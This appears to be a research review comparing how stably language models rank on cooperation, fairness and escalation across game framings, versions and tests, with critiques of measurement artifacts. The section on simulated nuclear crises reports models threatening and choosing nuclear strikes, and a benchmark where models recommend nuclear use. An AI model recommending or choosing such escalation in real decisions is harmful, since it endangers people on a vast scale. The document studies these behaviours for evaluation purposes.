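*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) changed the task without assigning the model a persona. Its main experiments collected over 1.2 million choices from five models as they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or just answered the question. The models chose between countries, for example which has better vibes, or between outcomes, such as saving a life or receiving money.

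Changing the task had a larger effect than rewording the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices between countries in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for a paraphrase. Across all five models, a model's rankings of the 50 outcomes under two different tasks correlated at 0.96 on average, but some individual outcomes changed rank considerably. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three settings.

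These results concern ipsative stability, which is how stable the order of preferences is within one model. The evidence on how models rank against each other comes from an exploratory appendix in which Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write about 100 topics in the same five settings. Each model wrote 500 texts per setting. Two automatic classifiers scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits, and the researchers subtracted from each score that of a fixed reference text on the same topic. They then ranked the nine models on each trait in each setting.

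The table shows four of the 11 traits and the average of all 11. The average correlations are calculated here from W with the formula given earlier.

| Trait | Kendall's W | Average correlation | Variance from model | Variance from task | Variance from interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 0.90 | 0.88 | 48% | 43% | 9% |
| Agreeableness | 0.75 | 0.69 | 65% | 5% | 29% |
| Anger | 0.69 | 0.61 | 46% | 14% | 41% |
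| Fear | 0.36 | 0.20 | 9% | 72% | 20% |
| All 11 traits | 0.66 | 0.57 | 40% | 40% | 20% |

With five settings, unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.20, so the order was moderately stable on average. For surprise, the models kept almost the same order even though the task accounted for 43% of the variance. The order was less stable for anger, where the task accounted for only 14% of the variance, because the models reacted differently to the tasks. For fear, the interaction between model and task was fairly small, but the lasting differences between models were even smaller, so there was little consistent order.

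The vlog script was the main exception. Its rankings correlated at only 0.36 on average with those from the other four settings, and leaving it out raises the overall average from 0.57 to 0.71 (calculated here). It was the only setting that required the model to write for someone speaking in the first person. Testing only articles and essays would have made the order look more stable.

Trhlik and colleagues warn that the differences behind these rankings are small. The median difference from the reference text was 0.3 percentage points and the largest was 8. For agreeableness, the trait closest to cooperation, all the averages fell within 0.7 points of one another. The researchers conclude that such leaderboards are "noisier than they look" and don't claim that models behave very differently from one task to the next. Noise tends to make an order look less stable, so the true correlation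 may be higher than 0.57. But even a perfectly stable ranking would be of little use to a buyer if the best and worst models differed by less than a point.

The nine models also have limited variety, since four are from the Qwen family and three are from Llama. The classifiers may respond to a genre's conventions as well as to the model's own tone, so some of the interaction could come from the classifiers themselves.

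In a smaller test, Chang and colleagues compared the kindness of five models, with no persona, on three sets of prompts: questions from r/AskReddit, moral dilemmas written by a language model, and requests that volunteers typed to a chatbot. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on all three. Grok 4 rose from fourth on the forum questions to second on the chatbot requests, while GPT 4.1 fell from third to last. The average correlation between the rankings is 0.70 (calculated here), close to the figure for agreeableness in the writing experiment. Both studies used automatic ratings of written text, so neither shows that a ranking based on choices in a game would be equally stable when the task changes.

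Asking the models to rate themselves changed the order more. Chang and colleagues had eight models rate their own kindness from 1 to 7, and these ratings correlated at only 0.41 with the kindness scores the models gave one another's answers (calculated for this report). Claude 4 Sonnet ranked third by those scores but gave itself the lowest rating of the eight. Grok 4 gave itself a 7 and ranked sixth.

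## Whether the order carries over to other games and newer versions

A new game is a harder test than a new framing because new payoffs can give a model a good reason to change its behaviour. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that maximises only its own points always defects, so it ranks below a model that cooperates half the time in every game. In a Stag Hunt with a partner it expects to cooperate, the first model always cooperates and ranks higher, so the order reverses without either model changing.

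If two models swap places between games, that is therefore weaker evidence against a lasting tendency than if they swap places between framings. An order that holds in a new game is also stronger evidence for a lasting tendency than one that holds under a new framing. Reigstad and colleagues found correlations between games of only 0.05 to 0.31 in people, so models would not have to be very consistent across games to match them.

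"Model" is also ambiguous, since it can mean an exact version (Claude Opus 4.6), a family (Claude Opus) or everything a developer sells. Researchers test exact versions but often draw conclusions about developers. A company that picks a supplier based on those conclusions is assuming that the next version will behave like the last.

### Twenty-five models and 38 games

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* makes the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and tests of trust. Ten of the games measure cooperation, among them four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. Average cooperation across these ten ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

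Models differed much less in skill. On a scale from 0 to 1, their success at coordinating with a partner ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and their competitiveness from 0.28 to 0.38.

Each model's cooperation rate is an average over ten games, so it can't show whether the order held from one game to the next. The trust games are a better test. In the basic version, an investor sends tokens, which are tripled before they reach the receiver, and the receiver decides how many to return. Affonso reports that trust rose with cooperation across the models, from an index of 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5.

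Developers whose models cooperate more also tend to score higher on trust, but Meta is an exception. Across the seven developers' averages, the Spearman correlation between cooperation and trust is 0.18, and it rises to 0.89 without Meta (both calculated here). Meta's only entry, Llama 3.3, came 21st of 25 on cooperation, at 20%, yet its trust index of 0.59 was higher than any other developer's average.

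Llama's results are also puzzling because its ranking against GPT-4o-mini reverses between two papers. In the public goods game of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Llama gave about 94% of its tokens and GPT-4o-mini gave roughly 75%. In Affonso's games, Llama's cooperation rate was 30 points lower than GPT-4o-mini's. The rewards and punishments in the public goods game may explain part of the reversal, but a buyer who had read only one of the papers would misjudge how the models compare in the other setting.

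Affonso also concludes that cooperation and hard bargaining are independent, because the shares that models demanded from each other fell between 32% and 51% whatever their cooperation rates. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison leaves out the Claude models that cooperate about 70% of the time, which never bargained with other models. Elsewhere Affonso reports that Claude models demanded 32–41% in one bargaining game and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more, so more cooperative models may well demand a little less.

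### The opponents differed

The 16 mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, five times per combination. The nine leading models played only fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move), once per combination. The two models behind the headline gap between 1.5% and 71.5% come from different groups.

Opponents affect cooperation rates because most models respond to what their partner just did. The table gives the rates for some of the models. Opus 4.6 is the only one that played only against fixed strategies.

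| Model | Overall | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, Haiku 4.5's in 50% and GPT-5 Nano's in 31%. If every model's partner had cooperated half the time, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds and Haiku 4.5 in about 37% (calculated here), which reduces the gap between them from 32 points to 12. This adjustment is probably too large, because tit-for-tat partners cooperate in response to the model's own cooperation. The four leading Claude models still come first after the adjustment,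 but GPT-4o Mini trails Opus 4.6 by 6 points instead of 21.

A bigger problem for any single ranking is that, among the 16 models that did play each other, the order after a partner cooperated has almost no relation to the order after a partner defected (Spearman correlation −0.08, calculated here). Gemini 3 Flash is first in one and last in the other. A claim that one model is more cooperative than another therefore needs to specify how the partner behaved. A buyer whose agent will deal with reliable suppliers needs a different ranking from one whose agent has to repair a relationship after a betrayal.

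Affonso presented every game in the same neutral way. The registered plan included tests with cover stories, stated goals and personality prompts, but Affonso did not run them at scale, so the study does not show whether the ranking holds when the framing changes.

### The last round

Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models had this information. Nobody can retaliate after round ten, so a self-interested player defects in that round. Cooperating in round nine then can't secure cooperation in round ten, so the player defects in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People mostly ignore this argument until late in the game, and 10–20% of them still cooperate in the final round.

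Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated at nearly the same average rate, 70% and 69%. In the final round, Opus cooperated 56% of the time and Sonnet 32%, a difference of about three standard errors (calculated for this report). Gemini 3 Pro was more extreme, cooperating in 54% of games in round nine and in none of its 61 games in round ten.

Affonso suggests that the Opus models value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that they may not be applying the backward argument. The second explanation seems simpler. Opus 4.6 nearly always repaid cooperation, and its cooperation rate hardly changed between rounds nine and ten, as expected if it kept copying its partner without regard to the game ending.

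Much of the order also disappears in the final round. GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano averaged 54%, 56% and 1.5% cooperation over the whole game, but all three were between 0 and 1.5% in round ten. This matters to anyone whose agent will make one-off deals, because those have no later rounds either.

### Newer versions

In Affonso's results for small models, two developers swap places in the order. The pairing by row is approximate because the companies released these models on different dates.

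| OpenAI | Cooperation | Google | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |

OpenAI led by 42 points in the first row and trailed by 50 in the last row. All six models belong to the group that played one another, so different opponents can't explain the reversal.

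The often-repeated fall in cooperation from 50.3% to 1.5% ends with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model than GPT-5 Mini, so it involves a change in size as well as generation. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, defection rises from 50% to 94%, a little less than double. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often.

Neither trend extends to the larger models. Cooperation fell from 54% in GPT-4.1 to 23% in GPT-5.3, then recovered to 48% in GPT-5.4. It fell from 56% in Gemini 3 Pro to 36% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 95% intervals before and after each of these changes do not overlap. Cooperation barely changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models. Turning on extended reasoning changed it by only half a point in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

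The decline in cooperation among OpenAI's small models may not have lasted either. Claude Haiku 4.5 allows a rough comparison between two studies, because it cooperated about 40% of the time both in Affonso's games and in the interrogation game of Han and colleagues. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate was 38 percentage points lower than Haiku's in Affonso's games, while the newer GPT-5.4 Nano's was 19 points higher than Haiku's in the interrogation game. The games and instructions differ, so some of this change may not be due to the new version.

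Among the 16 models that played one another, the developer accounts for 26% of the variance in cooperation rates (calculated here). Sorting the models at random into seven groups, the same sizes as the seven developers' groups, would account for 40% on average. Knowing who made one of these models therefore doesn't help a buyer predict how cooperative it will be, although Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation.

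The claim rests mostly on the nine leading models, among which the four Claude models rank highest. The pattern is real, but those four models are closely related and were released within a short period.

None of the studies discussed here includes a model released since mid-2026. Some models have shifted a lot after one update, so the published rankings are a poor guide to newer models.

### Strategic fingerprints

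Before Affonso's study, the evidence for lasting differences between developers' models came largely from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), which ran seven tournaments of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In six of them, two copies each of an OpenAI model and a Google model joined 20 simple programs, including tit-for-tat. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and successful players gained copies from one phase to the next.

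The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. A higher chance weakens the reason to cooperate, because retaliation is less likely. This changes the incentives, so it is a test across games.

| Tournament | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 10% chance of ending | 81% | 63% |
| Same models, 25% | 80% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 88% | 85% |
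| Same models, 10%, random player added each phase | 87% | 84% |
| Same models, 25% | 87% | 77% |
| Same models, 75% | 96% | 2% |
| Same models plus Claude 3 Haiku, 10% | 96% | 93% |

OpenAI's model cooperated more every time, even as Gemini's rate changed by 90 points. Few results in this field show an order holding across so large a change. But the researchers ran each tournament only once, several of the gaps are only 2 or 3 points, and five of the seven rows compare the same two models. In the 75% tournament, OpenAI's players died out after two phases, so the two figures in that row come from different sets of opponents.

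Payne and Alloui-Cros summarise each model's style in a "strategic fingerprint", which gives the probability that the model cooperates after each possible result of the previous round: both players cooperated, both defected, the model exploited its partner, or the partner exploited the model. This describes a model better than its overall cooperation rate, which also depends on what its opponents happened to do. OpenAI's models kept cooperating in most of these situations, while Gemini's retaliated and sometimes exploited cooperative partners. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving.

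Affonso also tested GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and found them in the same order, with cooperation rates of 50% and 29%. The order changed with newer versions. GPT-5 Mini is far less cooperative than Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5, a successor to the most forgiving model in the tournaments, cooperated after only 5% of defections in Affonso's games, compared with 18% for GPT-4o Mini.

### Strategies written to order

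*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) extends a 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues to four newer models. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then turned them into computer programs. A simulation began with four players of each type, and successful players replaced the others until only one type remained.

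The prompts came in three styles. One described the game directly, another disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third had the model criticise and rewrite its own strategies. The table shows the share of 500 simulations that ended with only cooperative players, followed by the share that ended with only aggressive ones.

| Model | Direct | Disguised | Self-criticism |
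|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53% / 2% | 45% / 12% | 70% / 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% / 2% | 48% / 5% | 39% / 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% / 2% | 47% / 24% | 47% / 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% / 14% | 43% / 19% | 40% / 27% |

The average Spearman correlation for cooperative endings is 0.18 (calculated here), but four models are too few for that to mean much, and they are nearly tied under the disguised prompt. The order reverses more clearly for aggressive endings, where Claude had fewer than GPT-5.4 Mini under the disguised prompt but far more after self-criticism. Both differences are much larger than the simulation noise. However, every run reused the same 75 strategies, so that noise doesn't include how much another batch from the same model might differ.

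These figures also reflect a model's skill, not just its willingness to cooperate. Cooperative players take over more easily when the aggressive strategies perform badly. Under the direct prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. So a model could look cooperative here because it is bad at writing aggressive programs.

Zúñiga Bolívar compares this result with an older experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which players could give to others and earn a reputation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in that experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash second and GPT-4o last. In the newer study an OpenAI model ranked first, and Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that a model's generation matters as well as its developer. That may be true, but the game and the measure also changed, so we can't tell from the two results which of these changes altered the order.

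In a small study, the order of the models held when their partners changed. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play 100 rounds of the game, either with one partner throughout or with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 cooperated every time in both conditions. Microsoft's Phi came last in both, cooperating 28% of the time with one partner and 50% with changing partners. The gaps at the top and bottom were so wide that the order there was unlikely to change.

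### Fairness

There is less evidence on fairness. In Affonso's study, Claude models offered 40–50% of the sum in the ultimatum game, where people offer about 40%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. At this coarse level, the models that made more generous offers were also the more cooperative ones.

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) studied the dictator game. The agents often preferred fair splits, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) changed their behaviour significantly. If most models split the money evenly, they differ too little to rank clearly.

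*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests models as responders. The researchers induced an emotion in each model, then offered it unfair splits of various sums. Sadness and disgust made most models reject more offers, as earlier studies had found in people. The researchers suspect that the models' training data included descriptions of this well-known effect. A change in the average doesn't show whether the models kept their order, so for fairness, the question of whether the same models stay more generous when the framing changes is still mostly open.

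### Escalation in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 each lead a nuclear-armed state in a territorial crisis. Every turn, both leaders chose simultaneously from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. The models saw a verbal description of each action but not its numerical value: 0 for returning to the starting line, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a first nuclear strike and 1,000 for full nuclear war. Of the 21 games, nine had no deadline in the story and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

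| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |

GPT-5.2 finished last by more than 100 points in games without a deadline and first by 2 points in games with one. A 2-point lead is effectively a tie, so the deadline games show that GPT-5.2 caught up with Claude, but not that it pulled ahead. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one, so testing it only without a deadline would have made it look like the safe choice.

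The deadline may not be the only reason the models behaved differently, because games with and without one used different stories. In one deadline story, the leader was told that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another, that defeat would mean the end of the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. A deadline that ends the game also changes its incentives, as the last round does in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that escalates near the end may be responding to those incentives rather than to the framing.

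The averages also depend on the hidden values. A first nuclear strike counts four and a half times as much as all-out conventional war, and another scale could rank the models differently.

The choice of threshold also changes the order. Claude reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat in 64% of its games, GPT-5.2 in 36% and Gemini in 29%. But only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because random accidents in the simulation escalated the action it had chosen, and Claude never reached it. A buyer worried about frequent threats would rank the models differently from one worried about the worst possible outcome.

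Payne sees parallels between these results and the earlier fingerprints. The fingerprints fit GPT-5.2's restraint without a deadline fairly well, but they fit Claude badly. Claude was the most forgiving model in the tournaments, yet it had the highest average escalation in the crises without a deadline. The Claude versions differ, which may explain the mismatch, but a single habit could also produce both results. Affonso found that later Claude models reciprocate cooperation and rarely forgive defection. A model with that habit would look cooperative among cooperative partners and escalate quickly against an opponent that keeps pushing.

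Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger sample of shorter decisions for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country that the model advised, and ran each of the 9,514 resulting prompts five times. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, which is from another Chinese developer.

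GLM's answers were nearly all threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely of the eight models to recommend no escalation, at 58%, and also the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, at 1.9%. The 1.9% rate is consistent with Gemini's one deliberate choice in Payne's games, though both are weak evidence.

Some changes affected the models similarly. For example, seven of the eight recommended nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. The effect was less uniform when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible, which raised the rate for three models. To close ERNIE's gap with GLM, those sentences would still have to raise ERNIE's rate by 15 points without raising GLM's.

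The remaining scenarios concerned arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues found that the most forceful model changed from one of these areas to another, but part of this variation is probably noise. In escalation, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly, compared with 10 in arms control, 5 in stopping another state's programme, and none in the decision to build weapons. Each of these three areas had only 25 scenarios, which would also have made real differences harder to detect. When no two models differ significantly, which one ranks first is little evidence of whether the order from the escalation scenarios broke down.

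## Whether a stable order shows a disposition

Suppose that one model cooperates more than another in every framing that researchers try. It is natural to conclude that it has a more cooperative disposition, meaning a lasting tendency that helps explain and predict its choices. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The models keep their order across a fair sample of framings.
2. The format of the test does not produce the order.
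3. The best remaining explanation is a lasting difference between the models.
4. A lasting difference of this kind is a disposition.

Even if all four are true, they make the conclusion probable rather than certain, because the best available explanation can still be wrong.

### Which framings make a fair sample

There is no list of all possible framings to sample from, so two researchers who write different kinds of stories may rank the models differently even if neither makes a mistake.

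The best reply is to make a narrower claim. In the interrogation game of Han and colleagues, much of the order of models stayed the same when the stakes or language changed, but almost none of it did when a selfish instruction replaced a cooperative one. The premise is therefore false for a full ranking of models across every framing tried so far, but much more plausible for certain pairs of models over a stated range of framings. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more than Claude Haiku 4.5 in all fifty combinations of language and stakes, and we can defend that claim without knowing how the two compare under every possible framing.

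### Response bias in personality tests

Even an order that never changes may come from the answer format. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-statement personality questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. They also used 24 measures of risk-taking, including choices between lotteries.

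Good questionnaires mix forward items, where agreeing indicates more of a trait, with reversed items, where it indicates less. "I worry about things" is a forward item for neuroticism and "I keep my cool" a reversed one. Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent i to item j as

x(i,j) = m + k(j) × [θ(i) − m] + b(i) + ε(i,j)

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one. The response bias b pushes every answer towards the same end of the scale, regardless of the item's content.

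Two respondents rate statements on a scale from 1 to 5. One is neurotic and unbiased (θ = 4, b = 0), and the other is average but inclined to pick high numbers (θ = 3, b = 1). Both answer 4 to "I worry about things", so a test with only forward items can't tell them apart. The neurotic respondent answers 2 to "I keep my cool", while the biased one answers 4 again.

The same logic applies to a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who average high on the forward items average low on the reversed ones, so the correlation ρ between the two averages is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ is positive. Bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents.

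Across the five traits in the questionnaire, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. Bias therefore accounts for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% between models. For agreeableness, the trait closest to cooperation, the figures are 16% and 81%, respectively.

Without the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 statements, the share due to bias is still 78–87% (calculated here). The bias isn't simply a habit of agreeing with the user, since some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end.

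A test with few reversed items makes this bias look like a reliable trait. Across 29 measures of personality and risk-taking, the more evenly a measure mixed reversed and ordinary items, the less consistent the models' answers were, with a correlation of −0.95 (−0.41 in people). On measures with almost all items scored in the same direction, a standard reliability score for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally consider good or excellent. On balanced measures, consistency fell to about zero.

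Meyer and colleagues also found that each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size, at least among tests of the same kind. Repeating a one-sided test would therefore rank the models in nearly the same order, but that order would provide almost no evidence about the trait.

Bias was weaker in the more capable models. It averaged 0.48 on the paper's index for the 46 open models and 0.23 for the ten proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average human profile. The open models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and half had no more than 7.5 billion, so the 81–90% comes from a sample of mostly small models.

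### A preference for option A

Choice tasks have the same problem. Suppose that models P and Q ignore the payoffs and choose by letter. P picks option A 90% of the time and Q picks it 60% of the time. The researchers write twenty stories for the Prisoner's Dilemma and always make A the cooperative option. P cooperates 90% of the time in every story and Q 60%, so the order is perfectly stable. Both models even satisfy within-model invariance. Swapping the labels exposes the mistake:

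| Model | Cooperates when A is the cooperative option | Cooperates when B is the cooperative option | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Q | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The average of the two rates estimates how often the model cooperates when the effect of the letters is removed. Half the difference between them estimates the bias, which is 40 points for P and 10 for Q. A third model that cooperates 70% of the time under one labelling and 64% under the other averages 67%. It is more cooperative than P, but if A were always the cooperative option, its rate would be 20 points lower than P's in every story.

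Shuffling the labels and reporting only the average doesn't fully solve this. P and Q would each score 50%, higher than any model that understands the game and usually defects. Researchers should therefore report the rate under each labelling as well as the average.

How much of this applies to the games depends on the models and the format. Lottery choices resemble two-option games, and Meyer and colleagues found more bias in the risk measures (0.51 on their index) than in the personality ones (0.30). They warn that behavioural tasks are "no refuge" from this bias. But personality items such as "I like to go to parties" make little sense for a language model, which may therefore default to a habitual answer. A game states its rules and payoffs, so a model has more information on which to base its choice. The 81–90% figure does not estimate bias in cooperation rates.

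Games allow a direct check on the effect of option labels. When Robinson and Burden swapped the letters, at most 21% of a model's decisions changed. Even if every change favoured the same letter, using only one labelling would have moved a model's cooperation rate by at most 10.5 points from its average across both labellings (calculated here). That shift could reorder models with similar rates but is far too small to create a 40-point gap.

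The check has to cover numbers as well as letters. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in six games, most of which ask for a number from 0 to 10. In the Weakest-Link game, each of ten players chooses an effort level and earns twice the lowest level anyone chose, minus their own, so a high number is cooperative. In the common-pool game, players take tokens from a shared pool and the remainder triples before they split it, so a high number is selfish.

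Small models, including two Qwen3 models and the smallest Gemma 3, chose 9.9–10.0 in the first game and 9.5–10.0 in the second. They would rank among the most cooperative models in Weakest-Link and among the most selfish in the common pool.

Those two results fit a simple preference for high numbers, but they also fit a selfish player who expects everyone else to choose 10. A third game makes the second explanation unlikely. Ten players had ten rounds to put 100 tokens into a common fund, or face a 50% chance of losing their savings. One token each per round was enough, but these models gave 8.7–9.8. At that rate the group reaches its target in the second round and wastes everything it gives afterwards. The larger models that Kumar and colleagues single out, such as Llama 3.3 70B, gave 1.0–2.1 tokens.

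### Patterns that bias can't explain

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found that models also differ in ways that a general lean towards one end of a scale cannot produce. Ten open models, nearly all with at least 20 billion parameters, rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how pleasant, exciting, concrete or moral each word is. Each model rated each word five times, which gave 74.9 million ratings in all. The analysis split each rating into five parts:

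rating = overall mean + consensus on the word + model's general bias + model's reaction to that word + noise

The repeated ratings separate a model's lasting reaction to a word from noise. These reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine a word seems. In simulated data without any such reactions, the share stayed below 0.04%.

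The reactions also formed a pattern across scales. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted a model's unusual ratings on one scale from its unusual ratings on the other 13. Depending on the model, these predictions explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much of the variance as predictions from another model's unusual ratings.

Their method looks for individuality in the interaction between model and word, and treats a constant difference between models as bias. Applied mechanically to games, it would classify a model that cooperates more in every framing as biased, and would count models as individual only if their ranking changed between framings. That would be a mistake if the researchers had shuffled the labels. A model that rates every word highly may just tend to give high numbers, but a model that chooses the cooperative action wherever it appears has to track what the action does. If the cooperative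 answer is always in the same place, a constant lead is hard to interpret because the model may just favor that position.

The word ratings therefore show that models can have lasting differences in how they respond to content, and Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. But the ratings don't show that any of these differences concerns cooperation. Each model rated the words with only one prompt per scale, so the patterns may not hold in a new context. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the patterns predict the models' other behavior.

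### Whether games predict teamwork

When two models receive identical prompts and settings and still behave differently hundreds of times, the cause must lie in the models or in something their providers add. It is harder to tell whether the difference reflects a disposition to cooperate, because one model may misread payoff tables and another may recite a textbook answer. A real tendency to cooperate should also appear in work that doesn't look like a game.

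Kumar and colleagues looked for this by having the same 41 models write scientific reports. Four teams, each with two or three copies of a model, analysed an artificial dataset on a subject such as animal populations or industrial sensors. All four teams drew on one budget, so if one team was wasteful, the others could be left with too little. Another language model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

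The table shows how much each score (from 0 to 1) changed when a model's behaviour in a game was one standard deviation higher. The analysis controlled for the model's behaviour in the other games, its size, whether it reasoned at length, and its scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. It also controlled for working conditions such as the task and the budget.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
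|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in Weakest-Link | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Giving to avert a collective loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Withdrawal in the O-Ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking from the common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking when players can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Giving to the group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Every 95% interval excludes zero except the one for +0.043. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a model's cooperative disposition is a distinct property that general ability doesn't explain.

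The table doesn't support the general conclusion that cooperative models make better teammates, which would require the cooperative choice to go with better reports in most of the games. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. A model that took one standard deviation more in both common-pool games would score about 0.35 higher on completeness (calculated here), so taking more seems to help teams finish. The two largest quality effects come from the common-pool games and have opposite signs, which often happens when two measures overlap so much that a regression can't easily separate them.

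Only O-Ring withdrawal points the same way for all three scores, but it isn't a simple measure of greed. Ten workers in two teams withdraw up to 10 units each from a shared pool. The worker loses 1 point per unit but does better work, and a team's output depends on the product of its members' quality. Every worker gets 20 points if both teams produce at least 50. By this report's calculation, each team produces about 23 if everyone withdraws 5 units, so the project fails, and about 54 if everyone withdraws 6, so it succeeds. Withdrawing up to 6 units therefore contributes to the project, and anything beyond that is mostly waste. A high average may just as easily reflect poor planning, or the same habit of choosing high numbers, as selfishness.

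The intervals are also too narrow. The 3,473 observations come from 41 models, about 85 for each, and a model's game scores are the same in all of its observations. The regression has no term for other reasons one model's reports might be consistently better than another's. If such differences made up a fifth of the unexplained variation, the intervals should be about four times as wide (this report's calculation). The O-Ring effects on quality and completeness would still be clear, but the O-Ring effect on accuracy would be borderline, and the effect of Weakest-Link effort could not be distinguished from noise.

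In the main analysis, the report results could also influence the estimated game scores. When the researchers estimated the game scores first, the O-Ring effects changed little, but the effect of common-pool taking on quality fell from 0.651 to 0.418.

So behaviour in one game seems to predict something about teamwork, though it may not be cooperativeness. Report grades are an indirect measure, because a team that shares generously may still analyse its data badly. A more direct measure would be how much of the budget each team left for the next. Fitting the analysis to some model families and predicting the results of others would test whether the analysis works for a model that a buyer hasn't yet tried in a team.

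### Whether any fixed quirk would pass

A stable order may seem too weak a standard, since a model with an arbitrary habit can meet it. Philosophers have a similar puzzle about the simplest account of fragility, on which an object is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample by David Lewis, in which someone who hates styrofoam tears up a styrofoam dish whenever they hear it struck. The dish would break if struck, but it isn't fragile. Conversely, a fragile glass in thick packing wouldn't break if struck, although it is still fragile.

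A model with no tendency to cooperate can seem cooperative if it favors option A and the cooperative choice is labeled A, as the bystander makes the dish seem fragile. An instruction to be selfish may hide a model's tendency to cooperate without removing it, just as the packing keeps the glass from breaking but leaves it fragile.

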